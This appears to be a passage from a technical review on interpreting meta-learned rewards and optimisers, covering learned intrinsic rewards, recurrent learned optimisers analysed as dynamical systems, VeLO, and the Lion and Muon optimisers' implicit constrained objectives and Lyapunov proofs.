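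These comparisons favour the learned reward, because the bonuses carry nothing over from earlier lifetimes. Going by the published settings, the outer loop for Random ABC used about 256 million steps of experience, or at least half a million lifetimes. Policies trained on the same distribution of tasks make a fairer comparison. Zheng and colleagues tried RL², a recurrent network that adapts through its memory, and MAML, which learns starting parameters from which a policy can adapt in a few updates. The learned reward did better than MAML but worse than RL², although it reached about the same final level as RL². Both methods start a new lifetime with a policy that can already move around the grid, while an agent with the learned reward has to learn this first.

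### Reading the reward from plots

Jenner and Gleave could draw every reward in their grids because each one depended on a single transition. Zheng and colleagues could plot only samples, because their network can give the same move different rewards after different histories, and even ten steps with four actions allow about a million action sequences.

Maps of the rewards over an agent's first 3,000 steps in Empty Rooms show that the learned reward drew the agent towards places it had not visited until it found the goal. When the agent found the goal early, the learned reward drew it back there without further exploration. The two hand-designed bonuses kept encouraging exploration and interfered with returning to the goal.

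The Random ABC analysis added up the intrinsic rewards along a path to each object, in a lifetime where the objects' own rewards were 0.2 for A, −0.5 for B and 0.1 for C. In the first episode, the total was highest for the path to A. In the second, it was highest for C if the agent had first gone to A, and for A if it had first gone to C. In the third, it was highest for A in both cases. Paths to B had negative totals throughout. This is better evidence than the map because the two histories differ in one choice, and the change in intrinsic reward follows from that choice. Adding up whole paths also gives some protection against potential shaping.

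A plot from Non-stationary ABC shows the intrinsic reward over time together with the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are. A few episodes before the swap at episode 500, the reward for current behaviour turned negative and the agent's choices became more random, so the agent was less committed to the old object when the swap came. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the learned reward was preparing the agent for the change.

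### New actions and a different learner

According to Zheng and colleagues, a reward captures what an agent should do and a policy captures how to do it. If so, a reward should remain useful to an agent with different abilities. They tested this in Random ABC with agents whose moves were reversed (left for right and up for down) and with agents that had four extra diagonal moves. The learned reward worked for both kinds of agent. Transferred policies did poorly with reversed moves, and neither RL² nor MAML could be used with the extra moves.

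The reversed moves are a hard test for a policy but an easy one for a reward. A new agent starts with random parameters and has to learn which action goes left either way, so reversing the actions doesn't change how hard the task is to learn if the reward depends only on changes of state, as Zheng and colleagues say it does. The diagonal moves are more informative because they allow transitions that never occurred while the reward network was training.

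The reward network was trained with actor-critic agents, which adjust a policy directly using a value estimate. It also helped Q-learning agents, which learn a value for each action and usually choose the action with the highest value. This supports the claim that the reward does not depend on the details of one algorithm, but both kinds of agent start untrained and have the same few episodes to learn in.

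A learned reward partly reflects the agent's limits, and the best reward can change considerably when those limits change. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, returned to the three corridors, this time with a visible worm and agents that could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. For agents with limited foresight, adding a bonus for actions not taken recently helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning. At a depth of eight, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, no other reward could improve on the designer's own. The bonus therefore compensated for the agent's limited foresight, although on a plot it would look like a property of the corridors.

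### What the plots would show if the answer were unknown

Zheng and colleagues knew what a good reward should do in each environment, and they used this to choose which histories to compare and how to describe the result. Their plots are good evidence that the network learned something that fits the design, but weaker evidence for any particular description of what it learned.

The intrinsic reward learned in Random ABC might be better described as encouraging visits that could reveal a better option than as encouraging curiosity about uncertain objects. B's extrinsic reward is exactly as uncertain as C's, since both ranges are 0.5 wide, yet the intrinsic reward steers agents away from B, which is never a better option. The two descriptions imply different behaviour when A's extrinsic reward is 0.8. C can't beat that, so an agent that has found A has nothing to gain from trying C, although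 C is still uncertain. The published plot uses an extrinsic reward of 0.2 for A, where trying C makes sense under either description. The training score would hardly help decide between them, because skipping C whenever A's extrinsic reward is above 0.5 adds only about 0.7% to an undiscounted lifetime total.

The anticipation of the swap is ambiguous in a similar way. In training, swaps always came at episodes 250, 500 and 750. The network may have learned those episode numbers, or it may penalise any object that has yielded high reward for nearly 250 episodes. Moving the first swap to episode 100 and leaving out the later ones would help distinguish the two. A learned reward tied to the episode number should turn negative shortly before episode 250, and one tied to how long the object has yielded high reward should do so shortly before episode 350. Someone who did not know about the swaps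 would see an unexplained dip and might well attribute it to a fault in the network.

Training an agent on the reward and watching how it behaves is not a reliable substitute for such tests. Jenner and Gleave note that when the agent performs badly, the fault may lie in the reward or in how the agent learned from it.

A reward with a simple enough form can be interpreted without plots. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched over rewards with only twelve adjustable numbers. Each reward has four "needs", which the agent relieves by seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, or operating a door or box. The agent earns reward when a weighted sum of the squared needs falls. In the reward that the search selected, only the need for new views grows back, so the agent earns reward for its first pickup, drop and toggle in each episode.

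Metoyer then planned to add an action that sets all needs to zero, which had not been available during the search. According to the formula, using it immediately gives a reward of 0.64, the most that the needs can provide in a whole episode, so pickups, drops and toggles then give no reward until the next episode. Metoyer predicted before the test that learning would collapse, and the average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136 on a task that the search had used. This is one result from a single-author preprint, with 20 runs per condition, but it shows that interpreting a reward function can predict behaviour in a condition that the search never included. Plots from the original task would not have included the action. With a recurrent reward network, an analyst would have to think of the action first and then query the network on histories that include it, which would be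 far from the training data.

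## Four learned optimisers analysed as dynamical systems

Learned optimisers with a memory pose a milder form of the problem Zheng and colleagues faced with their reward network, because such an optimiser may take only one number as input at each step. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues analysed four of these optimisers as dynamical systems.

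### Memory and readout

The optimisers treat every parameter separately. Let x be one parameter of the model in training and gᵏ its gradient at step k. The optimiser keeps a list of numbers h, its state, and at each step computes

hᵏ⁺¹ = F(hᵏ, gᵏ)

xᵏ⁺¹ = xᵏ + w·hᵏ⁺¹.

The function F is a small recurrent network, and the readout w·h is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state h. A model with 8,577 parameters needs 8,577 copies of the network, which share their weights but have separate states. The gradient is the only input, so the optimiser cannot access the loss, the value of the parameter or the number of steps so far.

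Hand-written optimisers fit the same equations. For momentum, the state h is a single velocity, F(h, g) is βh + g, and w is −α, where α is the learning rate (step size) and β is a number just below 1 that determines how slowly old gradients fade.

In the outer loop, each optimiser ran for 200 steps on problems from one task, and the researchers differentiated through all 200 steps to adjust F and w. The meta-objective was the average training loss over the run.

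| Task | What the optimiser adjusts | What varies or makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | The coefficients x in ½‖Ax − b‖² | Random A and b, so some directions curve far more steeply than others |
| Rosenbrock | Two numbers in (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)² | A narrow, curved valley and a random starting point |
| Two moons | 8,577 parameters of a network that separates two crescents of points | Random initial weights and a non-convex loss |
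| MNIST | 82,250 parameters of an image network that classifies handwritten digits | Noisy gradients, each computed from only 100 images |

Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the learned optimisers with momentum, RMSProp (which divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size) and Adam (which combines the two). For each task, they tried 2,500 settings of each standard optimiser and kept the one with the lowest average loss. The learned optimisers did better on all four tasks, over 64 test runs each. The tuning makes the comparison fair, but only for new problems from the task each learned optimiser was trained on.

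### The update function

One can see how an optimiser behaves by holding its state h fixed, varying the gradient g and plotting the parameter change, Δx = w·F(h, g). Maheswaranathan and colleagues call this curve the update function. For plain gradient descent, it is a straight line whose steepness is the learning rate. Gradient clipping, which caps the effect of large gradients, flattens the line at both ends. Momentum moves the whole line up or down depending on the velocity, and RMSProp changes its steepness.

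The learned optimisers' curves were also straight in the middle, so the researchers took the slope at g = 0 as the effective learning rate. This summarises a state of many numbers as one number that anyone familiar with ordinary optimisers can interpret. However, each curve describes only one state, so understanding the optimiser also requires knowing which states occur during training and in what order.

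### From an eigenvalue to a momentum timescale

A fixed point is a state h* that stays where it is while the gradient stays constant. The researchers found such points by numerically minimising ½‖F(h, g*) − h‖² for a chosen gradient g*. With g* = 0, the network near a fixed point is approximately linear:

F(h, g) ≈ h* + J(h − h*) + bg.

Here J is the Jacobian of the next state with respect to the current one, and b records how the gradient enters.

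Suppose the state has only two numbers, the fixed point is zero, and each step computes

h₁ ← 0.7h₁ + 0.2h₂ + g

h₂ ← 0.2h₁ + 0.7h₂.

The sum s and difference d of the two numbers follow separate equations, s ← 0.9s + g and d ← 0.5d + g, and 0.9 and 0.5 are the eigenvalues of J. If the readout is −0.1 times the sum, this optimiser is exactly momentum with β = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, and the velocity is s rather than either number alone. A single gradient of 1, followed by zeros, changes the parameter by −0.1, then −0.09, then −0.081, and so on, for a total of −1. The effect lasts for roughly 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 steps. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, it would last for about 100 steps and move the parameter ten times as far. The difference d halves at every step once the gradient is zero, and it does not affect the readout.

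A state with N numbers has N such combinations, called modes. Each follows

vⱼ ← βⱼvⱼ + αⱼg + constant,

where the size of the eigenvalue βⱼ gives a momentum timescale and αⱼ is the mode's learning rate. So any learned optimiser of this form behaves near a fixed point like momentum with several timescales, which other researchers had already proposed under the name aggregated momentum. The mathematics guarantees this much for any smooth F. Only the trained network can show whether it spends time near a fixed point and which modes matter there.

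### Momentum and clipping

On the first three tasks, the optimiser's state always settled at a single fixed point, and one or two modes dominated the movement around it. Moving the state along the slowest mode shifted the update function up or down, as the velocity does in gradient descent with momentum. The MNIST optimiser had a line of fixed points, and several of its modes acted like momentum with different timescales.

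The best evidence comes from an optimiser partway through training on linear regression, when it performed about as well as tuned momentum. The timescale and learning rate of its dominant mode matched the best settings for momentum, which can also be derived mathematically for this task. Running that mode on its own reproduced the full network's behaviour almost exactly. This is a strong test because it replaces the network with the proposed explanation. With further training, though, the optimiser outperformed momentum, so the match doesn't hold for the fully trained version.

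In all four optimisers, the update also levelled off as gradients grew large, a soft form of clipping. The Rosenbrock function shows why this helps. The gradient in the x direction is about −4,000 at the starting point (−2, −1) and −2 at (0, 0), on the valley floor. With a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent would move x by 40 at the first point and by 0.02 at the second. Clipping allows useful steps in the valley without such large jumps. On linear regression, nearly all gradients fell in the range where the optimiser's response was linear, so it hardly clipped.

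On MNIST, beyond a certain size, a larger gradient produces a smaller update. Maheswaranathan and colleagues saw this in optimisers trained from several random seeds but could not explain what purpose it served.

### Schedules and learning rate adaptation

People often raise the learning rate at the start of training and lower it later. The linear regression and MNIST optimisers did this too, although they received no step count. Their initial state lies away from any fixed point, so it drifts towards one even when every gradient is zero. This drift takes the place of a step count, because the effective learning rate changes as the state drifts. The drift is orthogonal to the readout weights w, so it doesn't move the parameter by itself.

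The researchers studied the response to large gradients by holding the gradient at various non-zero values and finding the fixed point for each. On the first three tasks, these points form an S-shaped curve, with the largest positive gradients at one end and the largest negative ones at the other. The update function is flatter near the ends. Several large gradients in a row pull the state towards an end and so reduce the effective learning rate, which recovers as the gradients shrink.

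RMSProp has a similar effect, but it divides the gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The learned optimisers adapt through the positions of their fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues call this mechanism new, whereas momentum, clipping and schedules are known techniques. They also noticed that the lowest effective learning rate on each task was close to the best fixed rate for momentum. They suggest that a fixed rate has to be safe for the largest gradient that might occur, while an adaptive optimiser can take bigger steps the rest of the time.

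On MNIST, adaptation used the line of fixed points instead. The state can rest at any point on this line, and the effective learning rate varies along it. Different kinds of parameters followed different paths. Biases, the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums, got much lower learning rates than weights, and later layers got higher rates than earlier ones. Nothing in the input identifies a parameter's type or layer, but biases tended to have larger gradients in the later layers, and the optimiser may be responding to this. The researchers stress that this is only a correlation. One could test whether gradient size causes the difference by scaling up the gradients of some weights to the size typical of biases and checking whether their learning rates fall.

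The evidence for most of these mechanisms is weaker than for momentum. The plots show that an optimiser has a certain response, but not how much of its advantage comes from that response. Finding out would require removing one mechanism at a time and measuring the loss. Maheswaranathan and colleagues concede that they do not fully understand how the mechanisms work together.

### What the meta-objective explains

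These mechanisms are enough to predict how an optimiser will respond to a series of gradients, but explaining why the outer loop selected them also requires knowing the meta-objective. A meta-objective of average loss favours early progress, because the loss is highest at the start. For example, one optimiser might start from a loss of 1 and cut it by 10% per step but get stuck at 0.01, while another starts from the same loss and cuts it by only 5% per step but never gets stuck. Over 200 steps, the average loss is 0.057 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so the outer loop would select the first, even though its final loss is more than 200 times higher. Something similar happened on linear regression, where tuned momentum was still reducing the loss late in the run but had a worse average.

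These optimisers receive a gradient from outside and would work on any loss that supplies one, so they do not define an objective as a learned reward does. Because they respond almost symmetrically to positive and negative gradients, reversing the sign of every gradient should make them increase the loss.

A built-in preference could still come from the resting state. If w·h* is not exactly zero, the parameter keeps drifting when its gradient is zero. In a direction where the loss is flat, a drift of 0.0001 per step adds up to 0.02 over 200 steps, which is too little for the outer loop to penalise much. Over 20,000 steps, the same drift adds up to 2.

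When a single momentum mode dominates and the steps are small, an analyst can also use momentum's Lyapunov function, which is the loss plus a velocity term. This function is a reasonable candidate for the implicit objective, but it has the same form whether the outer loop scored average loss, final loss or something else, so recovering it would not reveal the optimiser's bias towards early progress.

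### Stability beyond the training horizon

Training can diverge even if the optimiser's memory settles down when the gradient is constant. Maheswaranathan and colleagues held the gradient fixed when they looked for fixed points, but in training every update changes the parameter and therefore the next gradient. Suppose the optimiser with two numbers in its state minimises a bowl-shaped loss whose gradient is cx, where x is the parameter and c is the curvature. Its memory has eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.5 regardless of c, but training converges only if c is below 38. Above that, the parameter swings ever more widely.

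Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, studied this feedback on quadratic losses with noise. In their simplest model, each update combines an ordinary gradient step of size α with a learned multiple p of the gradient. In one dimension, this multiplies the distance to the minimum by

1 − (α + p)c

at every step, and training converges when the result lies between −1 and 1. With c = 10, p = −0.01 and no ordinary step, the factor is 1.1 and the parameter moves uphill. An ordinary step of α = 0.02 brings the factor down to 0.9. The ordinary step also has a cost, because α + p has to stay below 2/c and there is now less room for p.

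Harrison and colleagues used this analysis to redesign a learned optimiser with 197 weights. They added an ordinary update based on Adam and momentum, penalised large weights in the learned part, and divided its output by the recent size of the gradients. The original optimiser, trained on runs of 2,000 steps, diverged in longer runs. The redesigned version, STAR, remained stable for almost 100 times as many steps. With a suitable weight penalty, a STAR optimiser trained on a single small network that classified pictures of clothing could also train a transformer with 175 times as many parameters.

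STAR is easier to make claims about because part of every update has a known direction, which Harrison and colleagues achieved without having to interpret the learned part. However, they derived their stability conditions from quadratic losses, and they say it is unclear how closely neural network training resembles such problems.

### Symmetries and the distribution of updates

Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2023), in *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*, studied the path of the model's parameters rather than the optimiser's memory. Many networks have symmetries, which are changes to their parameters that don't affect the output. For instance, the output of a model that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ stays the same if w₁ doubles and w₂ halves. The loss is flat in the direction of a symmetry, so the gradient is always perpendicular to that direction. Sobotka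 and colleagues measured how far the updates of various optimisers were from being perpendicular to it.

Their learned optimiser was a recurrent network trained on small MNIST classifiers. It usually departed from the rule more than ordinary gradient descent or Adam did, especially in the first steps, when the loss fell fastest. Lion is an optimiser found by program search, and its departures grew more slowly but later became larger. Adding a penalty for such departures to the meta-objective produced much slower optimisers. The researchers suggest that the learned optimiser may move along flat directions to reach points from which the next step can lower the loss more.

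The departures may instead be a side effect of soft clipping and learning rate adaptation, because any optimiser that treats large and small gradients differently will break the rule. At w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.25, the gradient is proportional to (0.25, 2), which is perpendicular to the flat direction, (2, −0.25). If clipping makes both components of the gradient equal, the update is no longer perpendicular to the flat direction. The penalty doesn't settle the question, because it applies to the absolute size of the departure, which grows with the size of the update. The learned optimiser made its largest updates at the start, so the penalty may have slowed training simply by discouraging large steps. Dividing the departure by the length of the update would separate the two effects.

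Sobotka and colleagues also compared the noise in the gradients with the noise in the updates. Extreme values were much rarer in the updates, as one would expect from soft clipping, but the updates varied more between batches than those of gradient descent, Adam or Lion. The training runs in the outer loop had lasted at most 200 steps, and on two of the three kinds of network the loss began to rise after about step 500, which is the kind of failure STAR was designed to prevent.

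### VeLO, a much larger learned optimiser

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, trained a general-purpose optimiser on a wide range of tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computation (TPUs are Google's machine-learning chips). Maheswaranathan and colleagues needed a few hours on a single TPU core to train each of their optimisers. VeLO has two levels. A recurrent network with 512 units handles each tensor, such as the weight matrix of one layer, and its output sets the weights of tiny networks that compute the update for each parameter. The recurrent networks also share a signal with one another, and they receive the training loss, averages of past gradients and the fraction of training completed.

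VeLO's meta-objective was the loss at the end of training rather than the average loss, and its behaviour reflects this. When Metz and colleagues used it to train two models in runs of 1,000 to 10,000 steps, the loss fell sharply just before the end of each run. They warn that the loss can level off or even rise during part of a run. The meta-objective does not penalise a temporary rise, but someone who assumed that VeLO always reduces the loss might mistake one for failure.

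This behaviour relies on VeLO receiving the correct number of steps in advance. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) gave it step counts corresponding to 100% or 75% of the maximum running time. It reached the target training loss in time only with the lower count on a recommendation model, and only with the higher count on a graph network, because there the lower count made it settle too early on a poor solution. Metz and colleagues had reported that VeLO was more than four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate on about half of 83 benchmark tasks. Rezk and colleagues found that it was neither faster nor consistently better than its competitors across four other workloads. They point out that the 83 tasks were more like the ones VeLO was trained on.

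Metz and colleagues described VeLO's behaviour but not its internal mechanisms. They found, for example, that step sizes could differ by a factor of a million between tensors, and rose quickly before declining gradually. They left reverse-engineering as an open question and cited the earlier analysis as a model. Applying the same tools to VeLO would be much harder. An update function for VeLO has many inputs, so one curve per state is not enough to describe it. The fraction of training completed changes at every step, so any fixed point found by holding it constant exists only for that moment. One would also have to linearise the recurrent networks for all tensors together because of the shared signal.

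Searches of the preprint literature up to October 2026 found no mechanistic study of VeLO or any other large learned optimiser. *Adaptive Learning Guided by Bias-Noise-Alignment Diagnostics* (2025) still describes learned optimisers as often relying on "opaque internal states". Meanwhile, *Celo2* (2026) reports better results than VeLO on large tasks, including a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, after far less meta-training. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) improves Celo2 with a new training method, but Muon, a hand-designed optimiser, still reached the lowest validation loss at 1.3 billion parameters.

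## Lion, an optimiser found by program search

Searching over programs instead of network weights produces code that people can read line by line, which avoids the need to interpret a network like VeLO. Lion, an optimiser found this way, fits in a few lines of code, but researchers still needed a separate mathematical analysis to find out what it optimises.

### The search

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search over programs that take a model's weights, their gradient and the current learning rate, and return an update. A program can also store two variables per weight between steps. Each line applies one of 45 mathematical functions to constants or existing variables. Good programs are very rare. The researchers tried more than two million random programs on a task that needs little compute, and the best was still clearly worse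 than AdamW, a standard hand-written optimiser. AdamW is Adam with decoupled weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, separately from the gradient update.

They therefore started from AdamW and evolved it. The search kept a population of 1,000 programs. In each cycle it drew two at random, added a mutated copy of the better one and discarded the oldest program. A mutation inserted a line, deleted a line or changed one argument. To score a program, they trained a small model with it, which took up to 20 minutes on one chip, and measured the model's validation accuracy or perplexity (how badly a language model predicts text). Many mutations don't affect what a program computes, so they reused the score of any equivalent program they had already run. This cut the compute needed about tenfold, but the whole search still took around 3,000 TPU-days. *How Should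 We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) leaves such searches out of its experiments partly because scoring a program in reinforcement learning usually requires simulations that take a lot of compute.

The models people wanted to train needed over 10,000 times as much computation as these small tasks. In many runs, the score on the small tasks kept rising after performance on larger ones had begun to fall. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 times larger, then tested those that beat the baseline on tasks 100 times larger. The meta-objective was validation performance, first on small models and then on bigger ones. It did not include the size of the weights, which matters for Lion's implicit objective.

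### From the evolved program to Lion

Software removed the lines that had no effect on the selected program's output, and the researchers simplified the rest by hand. They deleted a hyperbolic cosine because the next step overwrote its result, and an arcsine and a clipping operation because the program performed no worse without them. Three lines computed a number's sign by squaring the number, taking the square root and dividing the original number by the result.

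The program updated its memory in two stages, with constants of 0.899 and 1.109, and the researchers merged these into one stage with a constant of 0.99. The product of the original constants is 0.997, which gives a memory of about 330 steps, compared with 100 for the merged constant. The published optimiser therefore differs slightly from the one the search found.

For a parameter x with gradient g and memory m, Lion does the following at each step:

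1. Mix the memory with the current gradient: u = 0.9m + 0.1g.
2. Keep only the sign: s = sign(u), which is 1 or −1.
3. Update the memory: m ← 0.99m + 0.01g.
4. Change the parameter: x ← x − α(s + λx).

Here α is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. The first step gives the current gradient about 11 times the weight of the previous gradient. Even so, a single gradient can reverse the direction of the update only if it opposes the memory and is more than nine times as large. Apart from weight decay, a parameter with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient, because the update uses only the sign.

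Lion stores one number per parameter where AdamW stores two. In the researchers' tests, some image classifiers were up to 2 percentage points more accurate when trained with Lion than with AdamW, but on some large language and image-text datasets the difference between the two optimisers was not statistically significant.

### Readable code with an unknown objective

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* describes Lion as interpretable, and anyone can work out a single update by hand, but that doesn't reveal where thousands of updates lead. Plain gradient descent with weight decay minimises the loss plus a squared penalty, ½λx², because the decay term, λx, is the gradient of that penalty. Lion adds the decay term after the sign operation, so its two terms don't add up to the gradient of the penalised loss.

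Chen and colleagues suggested that Lion works well because its sign operation adds noise to the updates, and that this noise helps models generalise. An image model trained with Lion had a higher training error than one trained with AdamW but was 2 percentage points more accurate on validation images. Their hypothesis concerns performance and does not identify the objective that Lion optimises. Liu recalls in *A Lyapunov Analysis of the Lion Optimizer* that his team at first did not believe Lion was a correct algorithm and tried hard to find a more principled variant.

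### A bound on every parameter

*Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that Lion minimises the loss subject to every parameter lying between −1/λ and 1/λ.

The points where Lion comes to rest show this. The memory stops changing only when m = g, and then u = g. The parameter stops changing only when sign(g) = −λx. If the gradient is not zero, x must be at 1/λ or −1/λ, and the loss would fall further if x moved outwards. If the gradient is zero, the sign can alternate between 1 and −1 and average to any value in between, so x can rest anywhere within the bounds. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard conditions for a stationary point of the loss within the bounds.

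For example, the loss ½(x − 5)² has gradient x − 5. With λ = 0.5, the bound is 2. At x = 2 the gradient is −3, so the sign term is −1 and the decay term is 0.5 × 2 = 1. They cancel, and x stays at 2. With λ = 0.1, the bound is 10 and x can reach 5, where the decay term is 0.5. If we ignore the memory, each step below 5 raises x by about half the learning rate, and each step above 5 lowers it by about one and a half times the learning rate. So x stays close to 5, taking about three steps up for every step down.

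A squared penalty of strength λ would instead lead to the point where x − 5 + λx = 0, or x = 5/(1 + λ).

| λ | Lion settles at | Squared penalty settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 4.55 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4.17 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10/3 ≈ 3.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

Multiplying the loss by 100 also affects the two differently. With λ = 0.5, the minimum of the penalised loss moves from 3.33 to 4.98, because the penalty is now small compared with the loss. Lion still settles at 2 because the sign of the gradient hasn't changed, so someone who had guessed the squared penalty would wrongly expect Lion's settling point to move.

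In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, Chen, Liu and colleagues found that the final training loss began to rise only when λ exceeded about 0.56. A bound would be expected to produce such a threshold, at the point where it starts to exclude the best parameters. But a weak squared penalty also raises the training loss very little, so this evidence is not decisive. The bound is another possible reason for the higher training error of the image model trained with Lion, but only if some of that model's weights had reached it.

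### The two phases of the proof

The fixed-point argument shows where Lion can rest, but not that it ever gets there. The proof of convergence has two phases. In the first, parameters outside the bounds move towards them. The last step of the update can be rewritten as

x ← (1 − αλ)x + αλ(−s/λ),

which is a weighted average of the current value and one of the two bounds. *LionMuon* (2026) uses this form and identifies it as a step of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a classic method for constrained problems. Each step multiplies the distance to the permitted range by at most 1 − αλ. With α = 0.01 and λ = 0.5, the distance halves at least every 139 steps. A parameter inside the range can't leave it, because an average of two permitted values is also permitted.

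Chen, Liu and colleagues observed this when they trained ResNet-18, an image network, with λ = 10. After about 200 steps, all its weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1. This result confirms only the first phase. Any optimiser that adds the same decay to steps between −1 and 1 would also bring the weights into this range.

The second phase needs a Lyapunov function. To keep the algebra short, consider one parameter, use the sign of m alone in the second step of the update, and make the steps infinitely small. With a convenient choice of time units,

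dx/dt = −sign(m) − λx

dm/dt = g − m.

The Lyapunov function for this system is

H = f(x) + |m| + λxm,

where f is the loss. Inside the bounds, λx lies between −1 and 1, so |m| + λxm is never negative. It plays the same part as the velocity term for momentum. It is zero when the memory is zero or when x has reached the bound towards which the memory pushes it. H changes at the rate

g(dx/dt) + (sign(m) + λx)(dm/dt) + λm(dx/dt).

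The expression sign(m) + λx equals −dx/dt. Substituting −dx/dt for that expression and g − m for dm/dt cancels the two terms that contain g and leaves (1 + λ)m(dx/dt), which equals −(1 + λ)(|m| + λxm). So H cannot rise, although the loss can rise for a while, as it can with momentum.

The full theorem also covers the mixing of memory and gradient. It applies in continuous time and assumes exact gradients and a smooth function in place of |m|, which has a corner at zero. A second theorem covers steps of finite size and allows the corner. It requires that the gradient of the loss doesn't change too abruptly and that the memory constant (0.99) is larger than the mixing constant (0.9). With finite steps, each step can raise H by an amount proportional to α², so H is guaranteed to fall only while the steps are small enough. Both theorems guarantee only a stationary point of the constrained problem,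 which may not be its best solution.

### When the bound fails to describe the result

Real gradients come from small batches of data, and the resulting noise can change the resting point. If λ = 0.1 in the example and each gradient has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10, the noise often gives u the wrong sign when x is a little below 5. The average of the sign therefore grows gradually with the gradient instead of jumping from −1 to 1 at zero. With a very small learning rate, x settles at about 4.3, where this average cancels the decay. A batch 100 times larger reduces the noise to 1, and x then settles at about 4.9. Chen, Liu and colleagues' theory covers a similar case, in which a function that rises in a straight line from −1 to 1 replaces the sign. The rule then minimises the loss plus a squared penalty within the same bounds, so the wrong guess about Lion becomes partly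 right when the gradients are noisy.

The constrained objective describes where Lion would eventually settle, but a short training run can end before the bound stops any parameter. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that if the parameters start no further than halfway to the bound and αλ is at most 1/(2K), where K is the number of steps, they never get more than three-quarters of the way there. With a learning rate of α = 0.0001 and λ = 1, the condition on αλ holds for any run of up to 5,000 steps.

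Small changes to the code can also remove the bound. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) applies the decay to a parameter only when the rest of the update also moves it towards zero. In the example with λ = 0.5, the rest of the update at x = 2 moves x away from zero, so the decay switches off and x continues to 5. The modified rule minimises the original loss and has a Lyapunov function without the bound.

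The bound therefore comes from the decay line, which was already in AdamW when the search began. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) cites a proof that AdamW also solves a constrained problem if it converges. The search may have kept the bound because it helped validation performance, or because no mutation that removed it scored better.

### From Lion to Muon

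The analysis extends to a whole family of rules. Replace sign(u) with the gradient of any convex function K(u), and the rule minimises

f(x) + (1/λ)K*(λx),

where K*(y), the convex conjugate of K, is the largest value of yz − K(z) over all z. For Lion, K is the absolute value. If y lies between −1 and 1, then yz − |z| is never positive and its largest value is 0. For any other y it grows without limit. The extra term is therefore zero within the bounds and infinite outside them. A variant of Lion that skips parameters with small u gets an additional penalty proportional to |x|, which favours solutions with many zeros.

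The hand-designed optimiser Muon also belongs to this family, but it treats each weight matrix as a whole. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. Muon takes the matrix of mixed memory and gradient and sets all its non-zero singular values to 1, which for a matrix with a single entry is the same as taking the sign. Chen, Li and Liu showed that K for Muon is the sum of the singular values, and that Muon with weight decay minimises the loss subject to every weight matrix having a spectral norm (its largest singular value) of at most 1/λ. This means that no layer's weight matrix may stretch any input by more than a factor of 1/λ.

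This constraint is stricter than Lion's. With λ = 0.5, Lion permits a 2-by-2 matrix whose entries are all 2, which has a spectral norm of 4, twice Muon's limit. *LionMuon* alternates between the two kinds of step so that training can reach solutions that Muon's constraint excludes.

Chen, Li and Liu's proof again has two phases, with one Lyapunov function for the distance to the permitted range and another for the loss and memory inside it. They also allow for noisy gradients, which add a term to their bound on how far Muon remains from satisfying the KKT conditions. Larger batches reduce this term but more training steps do not, which fits the example with noise. To prove convergence to a KKT point, they assume learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, along with further conditions.

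### Searching for Lyapunov functions automatically

Chen, Liu and colleagues found their Lyapunov function by working backwards "with some guesswork" from inequalities that had to hold. Two papers from June 2026 describe methods that automate parts of this work.

Yoon, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Systematic Understanding and Interactive Search of Lyapunov-Style Proofs in Optimization*, start from a numerical method that computes an algorithm's worst-case performance over a whole class of problems. The solution encodes a convergence proof that is often hard to follow. Their procedure converts this proof into one based on a Lyapunov function. It recovered several known proofs and led to four new ones, including one for ordinary gradient descent. The calculation grows with the number of training steps rather than the number of parameters, which may suit large models, but for minimisation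 problems of this kind it needs a convex loss and an update that is a weighted sum of past gradients with weights fixed in advance. Lion's sign operation breaks the second condition, as does any network that responds nonlinearly to gradients. The existing tool AutoLyap searches for Lyapunov functions directly, but only among quadratic ones, and Lion's function contains the non-quadratic term |m|.

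Mitrai and Tang (2026), in *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery*, search over formulas to find a Lyapunov function. They represent each candidate as a tree of arithmetic operations, exponentials, logarithms, constants and state variables. They use an optimisation program to find a tree whose value falls along recorded trajectories of the system. They then check whether the tree meets the required conditions over the whole domain, and continue searching if it doesn't. The method assumes noise-free data and a known resting point.

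It would struggle with a rule like VeLO. Every state variable must appear in the formula, and the recurrent network that handles a single tensor in VeLO has 512 units. A tree with that many variables needs at least nine levels below its root, and a full tree of that depth has 1,023 nodes. The final check would also have to cover the network's response to every possible input. Mitrai and Tang point out that verification already takes a lot of computation when a neural network represents only the Lyapunov function. Using a network for the Lyapunov function would also defeat the aim of reading the rule, because it would give the analyst a second black box to interpret.

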